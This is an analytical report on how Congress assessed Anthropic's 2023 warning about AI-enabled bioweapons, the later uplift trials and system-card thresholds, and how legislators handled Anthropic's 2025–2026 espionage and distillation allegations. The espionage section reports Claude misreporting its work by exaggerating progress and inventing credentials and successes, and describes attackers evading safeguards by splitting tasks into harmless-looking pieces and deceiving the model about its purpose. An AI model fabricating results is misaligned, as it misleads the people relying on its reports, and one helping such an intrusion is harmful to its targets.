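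Senators could also have learned more from the private briefing that Amodei had offered to any of them, but the hearing record does not show whether anyone accepted. The only such contact it mentions is a conversation between Blumenthal and Amodei, which Blumenthal did not describe as the offered briefing. He recalled hearing how Anthropic "went about testing" its model, but did not say that he had seen scores or a report.

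### What the senators had instead of data

The senators had several reasons to take Amodei seriously, none of them based on the study itself. One was the standing of the people involved. Blumenthal introduced the witnesses as "three true experts" and one of the most distinguished panels he had seen in his twelve years in Congress. He said Anthropic's founders wanted AI to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", much as the company describes itself. That morning, Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) had described Anthropic to readers in Washington as known for being "slow and careful" in releasing its technology. All the senators knew about the biosecurity experts who had done the testing was that Amodei considered them world-class.

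Because Amodei testified under oath, the senators had reason to think he believed what he was saying. Blumenthal probably gave more weight to the witnesses' agreement, which he kept mentioning. He referred to what "all of you" had said about the speed of change, superhuman AI and elections. On biology, he presented one company's finding as the view of "a number of you".

Amodei's report that government officials were alarmed may also have influenced the senators. A senator might well assume that officials with access to secret intelligence would recognize a real threat. But no official testified, and the senators did not ask which agencies those officials worked for.

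Finally, Amodei seemed to be arguing against his own company's interests. He asked Congress to require safety tests that Anthropic's own models would have to pass before release. In his written statement, but not in his speech, he also acknowledged "a real possibility" that rigorous standards would substantially slow AI development, which he thought might be necessary. No senator said that this apparent sacrifice made his warning more believable, so its effect on them is a guess. Such an effect would fit Blumenthal's view of AI development as a "gold rush" in which companies under economic pressure can cut corners, since a company that asks for rules would stand out.

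These signals could help a senator judge whether Amodei was honest and well informed, but not how often a model got a dangerous answer right or how much that would help someone who already had the internet. The senators may not have felt they needed to know this for the hearing. Blumenthal wanted to prepare legislation on licensing, testing and transparency, and he could defend all three even if the biological risk was five or ten years away. But evidence about the risk affects what a law should contain, such as which models it covers and how soon it takes effect.

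### How later witnesses used it

Tom Inglesby, a physician who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and other health disasters, testified to another Senate subcommittee on November 8, 2023. *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD* (Inglesby, 2023) cites Amodei's warning in two footnotes, both of which give the Reuters story as the source rather than the written statement or the transcript. It also cites Anthropic's blog post once.

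Inglesby used these sources with some care. The first footnote supports his statement that leaders in AI technology, government officials and outside research groups considered biological risks a high priority. The second supports his statement that many companies had made progress in trying to understand and address the risks of their models. Amodei's testimony is good evidence for both points because it shows what a company's leader was worried about and what the company was doing. Inglesby did not cite it as proof that models could help an attacker.

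Inglesby wrote that "preliminary evidence" pointed to a risk in the foreseeable future and that more study was clearly needed. He added that he had been briefed on early technical studies by nongovernmental research teams, which he called "quite worrying". He did not name the teams or describe their results. The studies may have included Anthropic's, or they may have been entirely separate. Either way, a second Senate subcommittee heard about unpublished findings from a witness who had learned of them in a briefing. Inglesby was at least independent of the AI companies and an expert in the field, so his judgement adds something that Bengio and Russell could not.

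He was also worried about a wider set of tools than Amodei was. Besides chatbots, he discussed biological design tools, which are specialised AI models that predict or design biological structures such as proteins. He asked Congress to commission a rapid assessment of whether existing policy dealt with the worst risks. He also asked it to require developers of high-risk models to test them, supervised by an agency that would audit the results, which would mean Congress no longer had to rely on a company's summary.

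A month later, on December 6, Casagrande, who had worked on the testing itself, described it to a Senate forum on worst-case risks. The forum was one of a series on AI that Charles Schumer, the majority leader, held outside the committee system. Casagrande gave more detail than the Judiciary subcommittee had heard in July. But Schumer had invited him, and nothing connects the invitation to a request from Blumenthal or his colleagues.

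### The executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023, three months after the hearing. It contained the strongest federal measures of the period on AI and biology. According to Inglesby's summary, the order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. It also told the Department of Energy to build tools for testing what AI models could do in biology, and the Department of Commerce to make companies report on how they produced and protected the most powerful models and on the results of their red teaming.

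The order also required the White House science office to set up a framework for companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and customers, so that they could spot dangerous requests. Researchers with federal funding would then have to buy from companies that followed the framework.

Parts of the order resemble what Amodei had asked for in July. He had recommended NIST as the agency to oversee testing, and he wanted companies to protect their models against theft. But the order's most concrete biological provision, the screening of synthetic DNA, has no visible link to Anthropic's testimony. Amodei had not mentioned it in his recommendations, and Inglesby wrote that his own centre, other biosecurity researchers and leading DNA manufacturers had been calling for it.

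Officials were also considering the subject before Amodei spoke. Inglesby cites an October 2022 letter in which Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, urged the White House to address biosecurity risks from AI. On July 21, 2023, four days before the hearing, the White House announced that leading AI companies had volunteered to have outside experts test their models, partly to guard against biosecurity risks. Anthropic was one of these companies, so it may well have influenced the White House, though in meetings and briefings with no public transcript.

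Bloomberg Law reports that Casagrande brought White House officials a small black box of test tubes to show them what a chatbot had told him about making a dangerous pathogen. A demonstration like this can make a greater impression than pages of testimony, but like the July hearing, it does not show what a person could have found out without the chatbot.

Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris warned in a speech of "AI-formulated bioweapons" that could endanger millions of lives. Semafor reported her speech, the order and Amodei's July testimony as signs of the same worry, without claiming that one had led to another. The public evidence shows little more than that the order came after the testimony and shared its concern, and that Anthropic had briefed officials in the months before.

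President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including its provision for reporting red-teaming results to the Commerce Department. That reporting would have shown officials some of the labs' unpublished tests. The rule for federally funded buyers of synthetic DNA partly survived because Executive Order 14292 renewed it in May 2025, according to a guide by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan then called for the government to enforce the rule instead of accepting voluntary assurances.

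The White House also lost many of its experts on biological security to cuts early in Trump's second term. It had as many as 30 staff working on the subject by the end of Biden's term, former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By August 2026, the White House was trying to strengthen its defences again, as officials grew more afraid that AI could make it easier to create deadly pathogens.

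### Proposals in Congress

Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for AI legislation in September 2023. At the hearing that month, Blumenthal summed it up as licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, an independent oversight body, protection of national security, transparency about AI models, and legal liability for harm. He did not mention biology. Amodei's testimony may have strengthened his resolve, but Blumenthal had already listed licensing and transparency among his ideas in July, before any of the witnesses spoke.

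Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023. In September he heard more disagreement than he had in July. Smith supported licences for advanced models, while Dally dismissed uncontrollable general AI as "science fiction" and warned that no country could control access to the technology. Neither addressed Anthropic's biology claim in his opening statement. Congress did not enact the framework.

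Two bills from 2023 dealt directly with AI and biology. Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, called for the Department of Health and Human Services to assess whether AI could help someone develop dangerous pathogens, and to prepare for such threats. They announced the bills a week before Amodei testified, so his public warning cannot have prompted them. Neither became law. The assessment would have been more useful to Congress than another warning, because legislators could have compared a government study with Anthropic's.

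In April 2024, four senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, proposed federal oversight of the most powerful models to guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Amodei had named the same four fields in his written statement, but this is a common way to group the most serious dangers, so the overlap doesn't show that the senators took the list from him. The four and a fifth senator introduced a bill in December 2024, days before that Congress ended, and it lapsed. Romney retired the following month.

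Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, and to give the department the information it needed for the tests. The government would then have its own test results. Neither senator had asked Anthropic for test results at the 2023 hearing. The bill has not become law.

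## Did the forecast come true?

Whether Amodei's forecast came true depends on what he meant by it. He spoke on July 25, 2023, so "two to three years" later meant July 2025 to July 2026. By the end of that period, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its best models would seriously help people with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon. But no published test had shown a model supplying "all the missing pieces", and there was no public sign of the many new attackers he had described.

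### Three readings of the forecast

To score a forecast, a reader needs to know what event would count, under what conditions, and how likely the forecaster thought it was. Amodei left the event and the probability vague, and he stated the condition only in writing.

He did not say how many pieces were missing or who was missing them. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory lacks far more of them than a trained virologist does.

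The written forecast was based on the assumption that there would be no safeguards. The large developers had safeguards by 2025, so the forecast has to be scored on tests of models with the safeguards removed.

The missing probability matters just as much. One common method of scoring, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

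score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. If the event did not happen, reading Amodei's "substantial risk" as 10 percent gives him a score of 0.01, which is excellent. Reading it as 70 percent, which would fit his use of "likely" later in the hearing, gives him 0.49, much worse than if he had said 50 percent.

There are at least three reasonable readings:

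- Complete knowledge: a model without safeguards could reliably tell people who lack specialist training everything they needed to know for a large-scale biological attack. This is closest to the written statement.
- Serious possibility: informed people could no longer dismiss the chance that a model had this ability. This reading puts the weight on the word "risk".
- Actual attacks: AI had enabled many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. This is the literal sense of the speech.

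### Tests before the window opened

In January 2024, two other organisations published studies that compared people who had a model with people who didn't, which Anthropic's study had not done. One was RAND, whose head Amodei had cited in support of his warning. Its researchers Mouton, Lucas and Guest had people plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference between the plans. The participants used public models, which sometimes refused to answer, so the study measured what an ordinary customer could get from them, not everything they could have provided without refusals.

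OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. The model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. These differences were not statistically significant either. Both studies came too early to show whether the forecast was right, but they fit Anthropic's view in July 2023 that the effect was "likely small today".

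Models had improved by March 2025. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes small experiments in which employees and outside participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups with Claude seemed to do better than groups with only the internet, but even the best plan made with a model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps.

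Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards. Its policy required these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons. The company's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reported trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, along with expert red teaming and automated tests. Anthropic did not claim that the model had crossed the threshold, but later explained that better test results meant it "could no longer confidently rule out" such help. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quoted Anthropic's description of its use of ASL-3 as "precautionary and provisional" and asked whether tests like these measure the real danger.

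The March and May conclusions are compatible because a model may be unable to guide a novice reliably and still be capable enough that its developer cannot prove it harmless. Anthropic's policy requires safeguards unless the company can show that the model is safe, which is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic. But this means that a decision to add safeguards is weak evidence that the model has the dangerous ability.

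OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology under its own policy. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that Google also strengthened its safeguards that year, and that none of the three companies could still rule out that its models would help people with little scientific background. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because each company judged its own models and they considered some of the same tests. One was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from the non-profit SecureBio. Leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent.

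### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use a model's knowledge at a laboratory bench, which a high score on a written test does not show. The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, so Amodei's forecast window opened during it.

The team recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used harmless materials, and nobody taught them the methods. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

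Participants in the model group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off. The trial therefore matches Amodei's written condition more closely than RAND's study did.

The main measure was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759).

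The smaller measures look somewhat better for the models. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group also got further through the procedures and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

The researchers pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a language model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95 percent probability of falling in that range if the statistical model is right. Language models may therefore have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their success. The team devised this analysis after seeing the trial's low success rates, so it deserves less trust than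 the main result.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the much lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, concludes only that there was probably no large effect on the core tasks.

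In mid-2025, AI models still did not supply some of the missing knowledge that Amodei had predicted they would, at least to users who could not tell a good answer from a bad one. The trial would not count against his forecast if the novices had known what to do and failed only because they lacked hands-on skill. But the models did best in cell culture, which experts had expected to depend heavily on that skill. They did badly in assembling DNA, where participants needed correct technical information and the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. A later analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND also found frequent wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

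More skilled users might have got more out of the same models. For example, two fifths of the model group never uploaded an image to ask for help. But people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful in cell culture. The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

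The researchers were independent of the labs in most respects. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, and it had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. But the funders had no authority over the design, and Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the participants began. It is also unclear which result the industry would have wanted, since a finding of no uplift makes the products look safer but the labs' warnings look exaggerated.

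Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, that it cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. He proposes a new trial about every six months. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial of 2026 models, so the best experimental evidence covers only the beginning of the period in Amodei's forecast.

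### Tests on a computer

Novices gain much more from models when the task is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of biology tasks, the model users were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The study came from Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and SecureBio, which helps write Anthropic's tests.

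Novices still did worse with the models than the models did alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 28 percent, about half of what the latest models scored on their own. Either the novices did not ask for the right things or they overruled correct answers, so a model's own score overstates how well a beginner does with its help.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. This is the best independent evidence for Amodei's forecast. Models had been unreliable at this hard step in 2023 but could now do it, at least on paper.

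Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that models help with research and planning but argues that most of the hard stages are physical and need years of practice. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so help with a few of them changes the overall odds very little. This is a strong argument against expecting many new attackers, but a weaker one against the written forecast, which was about knowledge. The boundary between knowledge and skill is blurry, though, because understanding why an experiment failed is a kind of knowledge that people usually gain by doing experiments.

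### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

Evidence about the later part of the window comes mainly from Anthropic, which made the forecast. In 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic scenario, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable.

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, about six weeks before the window closed. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to a few vetted partners.

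The card uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. CB-1 is much closer to Amodei's warning because it concerns people who could not manage without help.

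Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it said it was hard to tell "with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold. It judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said this decision was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

That last statement is the most alarming of the three, but it only partly supports the 2023 forecast. Amodei had warned that more actors would become capable of an attack. A well-resourced group may already have scientists and a laboratory, so a model can speed up its work without increasing the number of actors capable of an attack.

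The main human tests behind these judgements were small. In one, five teams planned a catastrophic biological scenario using a version of Mythos 5 with its safeguards removed. Each team had a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but Anthropic stress-tested the plans and found critical gaps in every one. The model helped least with acquisition and production. Since all the teams had the model, the trial did not measure how well they would have done without it.

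In a second exercise, six biologists each worked with a language-model expert to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease beat all three pairs that had one. Outside graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. This is impressive, but such an estimate is much weaker evidence than having a second group do the same work without AI.

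The red teamers also found that Mythos 5 made overly optimistic plans and occasional errors that would be catastrophic if nobody caught them. Anthropic added that it could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release, so it did not know whether they would work.

Anthropic's decisions on other models follow the same pattern. Also in June, Anthropic judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited uplift to actors who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain. In July, as the window closed, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It concluded the same about Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

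These decisions are also a poor measure because Anthropic can rewrite the thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. It may have been one, but a model that can "significantly uplift" well-resourced actors would come very close to meeting the old threshold, and might meet it, without meeting the new one.

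### How the readings score

On the complete-knowledge reading, the forecast probably had not come true by July 2026. Models without safety classifiers were still giving novices wrong answers on steps that depend on information when the forecast window opened. Shortly before it closed, teams that included a trained biologist used the most capable model Anthropic had ever trained and still could not produce a plan without critical gaps. This conclusion is uncertain because there were only five teams, and some of the gaps may have been practical ones that more knowledge would not have filled. A better-prepared team might also have got more from the same model.

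The forecast holds up much better as a warning of a serious possibility. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing and two months before the forecast window opened, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models would significantly help people with basic training. The independent results on computer-based tasks add evidence beyond the company's own assessment.

The standard is still easy to meet. METR notes that companies used to rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. Once models outperformed the experts, the tests could no longer rule out danger, but they also hadn't shown that a novice could succeed in a laboratory. The companies' doubt has therefore grown both because the models improved and because the companies lost a convenient way to prove them safe.

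The forecast failed as a prediction of actual attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had yet happened. It also quoted a recent essay in which Amodei still worried about what would happen "if" malicious people gained an easy way to kill millions, which suggests that he did not think they had one yet.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that might have helped someone develop weapons, and Anthropic banned accounts over them, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. But the users were scientists, and Anthropic could not tell whether their work was legitimate, Volz reported in The New York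 Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The cases do not show that AI had turned untrained people into attackers.

Senator Blumenthal's more dramatic version, in which an AI develops a pandemic virus on its own, has not happened either. In October 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project independently.

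The absence of attacks is weak evidence of what the models can do. Very few people want to commit mass murder with a disease, and those who do might fail for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. The safeguards may also have stopped some of them. If warnings like Amodei's encouraged companies to build those safeguards, the warnings helped make the literal prediction false, and it would be odd to hold that against him.

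### Was the forecast justified in 2023?

Amodei made one forecast, without a number, and one outcome cannot show whether a forecast was well reasoned. Suppose one analyst studies a danger thoroughly and gives it a 10 percent chance, while another, who knows nothing about it, guesses 40 percent. If the event doesn't happen, the result favours the careful analyst by only 1.5 to 1, because the two analysts gave that outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. If the event does happen, the result favours the guesser by 4 to 1.

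The forecast would also have to come true for the reason he gave. He extrapolated from growth in chips and algorithms. If models had learned to supply every missing step because developers found a new training method, or because someone connected them to specialised biology software, he would have been right about the date but not about the cause.

Later studies provide slightly better evidence about his claim on the models of 2023 than about his extrapolation. Six months after the hearing, RAND and OpenAI found weak effects, which is consistent with his report that models filled in some steps "incompletely and unreliably". But those studies used different models and tasks, and they cannot show what Anthropic's experts saw or whether two or three years was a reasonable inference from it.

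The laboratory trial gives some idea of how hard that inference was. Hong and colleagues report that biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 percent of those without. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent. The forecasters greatly overestimated how much the models would help, even though the models already existed and had published test scores. Amodei had less to go on in 2023, when he was predicting what models two or three generations later would do.

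## How can Congress check attacks that only the company saw?

Congress can check a company's account of an attack by questioning others who hold part of the evidence, such as the victims, rival AI companies and security agencies. Legislators did little of this questioning in two cases where Anthropic's evidence came mostly from its own usage logs. In the first, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. In the second, it accused Chinese AI companies of collecting millions of Claude's answers to train their own models.

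### From the espionage report to the hearing

Anthropic published its espionage report on November 13, 2025. On November 26, the chairmen of the Homeland Security Committee and two of its subcommittees invited Amodei to testify and summarised what the company had made public (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). The attackers, whom Anthropic called GTG-1002, had targeted large technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and several of the break-ins had succeeded. Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical workload", though it sometimes exaggerated its progress or made up login credentials.

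The chairmen relied almost entirely on Anthropic's account. Eleven of the letter's 12 footnotes appear to refer to Anthropic's report, and the other cites a Wall Street Journal article from the same day. Yet they stated as their own view that the incident "demonstrates" what state-backed hackers can do with American AI systems. They asked Amodei to testify but did not ask him for documents.

Anthropic sent Logan Graham of its Frontier Red Team, who testified under oath on December 17. The other witnesses were Royal Hansen, a vice president for security at Google; Eddy Zervigon, who runs the encryption company Quantum XChange; and Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor. The hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services, so members had several subjects to cover in five-minute rounds.

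Graham was fairly open about the attack's limits. In the printed record of the hearing, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he wrote that Claude frequently made things up, including successes. Human operators still had to approve the important steps, the attackers used no fundamentally new techniques, and most of the attempted break-ins failed. Anthropic noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

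He did not name any victims or say how many accounts or requests there were, and said only that "a small number" of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic had collected technical indicators, such as network addresses, that help defenders recognise the same attackers elsewhere. It shared these with partners, including other frontier labs, but did not publish them.

When the report came out, some security researchers complained that without indicators they could not look for the campaign in their own records. Graham did not address the complaint at the hearing, though his account of sharing with partners partly answers it. Attackers who learn what gave them away can change their methods, which is a good reason for secrecy while an operation is under way, but a weaker one once the company has banned their accounts and announced the campaign.

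### What the logs can show

The figure of 80 to 90 percent is hard to interpret because people used it to measure different things. In his written statement, Graham meant the share of the campaign's tasks that Claude automated. In his speech, he meant the share of work "that previously required humans to do". The chairmen had applied it to the tactical workload. These can differ a great deal. If Claude examined hundreds of systems that a human team would have skipped, it could do 90 percent of the tasks but save much less than 90 percent of the labour.

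Anthropic's logs also cover only the work that passed through Claude. The attackers had built their own software framework, controlled a network that hid their location, and had to check Claude's results because so many were false. Much of that work probably left no trace in the logs. Suppose Anthropic counted 100 tasks, Claude did 85 of them, and the attackers did another 50 elsewhere. Claude's share of the total would then be 57 percent. Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. He did not explain how Anthropic had arrived at either number.

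The logs are even less reliable for counting successful break-ins. Claude sometimes claimed successes that had not happened, so confirming one requires examining the target's own system. Anthropic had notified the affected organisations and may well have checked with them, but Graham did not say so.

He did explain why Anthropic had "high confidence" that the attackers were affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party. The network they hid behind contained technical evidence of the affiliation, their targets matched the party's known targets, and they kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays. The technical evidence could be strong, but he did not describe it. Criminals and other governments may be interested in the same targets. Working hours only narrow down the time zone, which China shares with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia.

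The detail about holidays is more specific, but it doesn't fit easily with the dates Graham gave. He said Anthropic detected the attacks in mid-September 2025, no more than two weeks after the first confirmed one, and the response took ten days. China had no national public holiday between early June and October 1 that year. Anthropic may have traced the accounts back to the spring or seen the same group again in October, either of which would explain the mismatch, but nobody at the hearing asked about it.

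Some members went further than Graham had. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said the Chinese government had launched the "first-ever AI-powered cyber attack against our country" that anyone knew of. Graham had blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party and had described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may have been American, but Graham did not say so. None of the witnesses corrected Magaziner.

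### What the members asked

No member asked for the logs, the indicators or the victims' names. The most detailed question about the attack itself came from Magaziner, who asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice it. Graham answered that the attackers had hidden their location, divided the work into harmless-looking pieces and deceived the model about its purpose. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether a person or software had found the attack, and Graham said automated detection had triggered a human investigation. These questions about Anthropic's defences were useful, but the answers gave the committee no way to confirm the company's account of the attack.

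Two members came close to asking who else could confirm Anthropic's account. Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked what the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, could see of such attacks. Graham was not familiar with what they could see. Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican who chaired one of the subcommittees, asked which part of the department he should thank for working with Anthropic. A precise answer would have told the committee which officials to call. Graham said he was no expert on the department's components and offered to follow up, but the printed record contains no follow-up.

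The members also missed a chance to check Anthropic's account with Hansen, who was on the same panel. Anthropic had shared its indicators with other frontier labs, but nobody asked him whether Google had received them or had found the same group in its own logs. Hansen referred only to "the attack described by Anthropic". He reported that Google had found malware that used language models in active operations. This supports Graham's general warning that attackers were starting to use AI, but it does not show that GTG-1002 did what Anthropic alleged.

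Coates was not an independent source on this point either, because his written statement cited Anthropic's web page. He added that the important development was the use of AI to coordinate the attack, and that the attack might not have shown any new methods.

After the hearing, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, asked Graham in writing how AI safety should keep pace with quantum computing. Graham recommended permanent authority for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, along with formal channels for sharing threat intelligence and strong export controls on chips. He cited the espionage campaign as proof that attackers were already probing frontier models. The House Committee on Homeland Security printed the question and answer. The committee thus got a written answer from Anthropic, which the Senate apparently did not get in 2023, but Walkinshaw had not asked about the evidence.

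Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, spent much of their time criticising President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Magaziner used the attack as his main argument. It therefore mattered whether Anthropic had identified the attackers correctly, because a criminal group's use of Claude would be weak evidence of what the Chinese government might do with better chips.

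Brecheen admitted at the start that many members felt "really unqualified" to discuss the subject. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who presided, ended the hearing by proposing a working group of outsiders that would report back to Congress. Such a group might have given members the technical help they lacked, though Ogles did not suggest that it examine Anthropic's evidence.

### Claims about copied models

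Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a blog post of February 23, describes it as a common and legitimate method that labs use to make smaller versions of their own models. The company alleged that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

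VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and at least 150,000 to DeepSeek. These add up to about 16.55 million, which agrees with Anthropic's total. DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three and the first that Anthropic named, accounts for less than 1 percent of the total.

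The fraudulent accounts also mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones, according to VPN Central. If Anthropic counted every exchange on a suspicious account, its total includes some that were unrelated to copying Claude.

Press reports sometimes overstated the allegation. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the labs of violating "corporate law", but in the passage the magazine quoted, the company alleged only a breach of its own terms and restrictions, which may be serious but is not the same as breaking a law.

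OpenAI reportedly made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a 2026 memo to the House select committee on China. The memo gives some support to the claim that Chinese labs were copying American models, but it cannot confirm Anthropic's numbers because OpenAI does not see Claude's traffic.

On June 10, Anthropic made a larger allegation in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee. The company accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models, of generating 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Unlike Graham's testimony, the letter was not sworn, so at most the false statements statute covered it.

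The public learned what was in the letter from press reports, which differ slightly on the number of accounts involved. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba*, citing Reuters, says nearly 25,000 and dates the campaign from April 22 to June 5. The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* says more than 25,000. The difference is trivial, but resolving it requires the letter itself.

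Who was responsible matters more. Ofonagoro (2026) wrote of "Alibaba-linked operators", who could be employees, contractors or resellers of access to Claude, but the headline, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, named Alibaba itself. The News International inferred that the Chinese state was involved because Anthropic had told the senators that the attacks were "growing in intensity and sophistication". But a commercial company could carry out such attacks without a government's help.

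Punto Informatico reported that Anthropic also told legislators the campaign could help Chinese developers approach the abilities of its Mythos model, which is particularly strong in cybersecurity. Anthropic cannot confirm this forecast from its logs. The alleged campaign collected answers from earlier versions of Claude and ended before Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Those answers may have been very useful for training, but how close they could bring Qwen to Mythos depends on Alibaba's own data and methods, which Anthropic could not see.

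None of the accused firms appears to have answered these figures in public.

### Tracing the numbers

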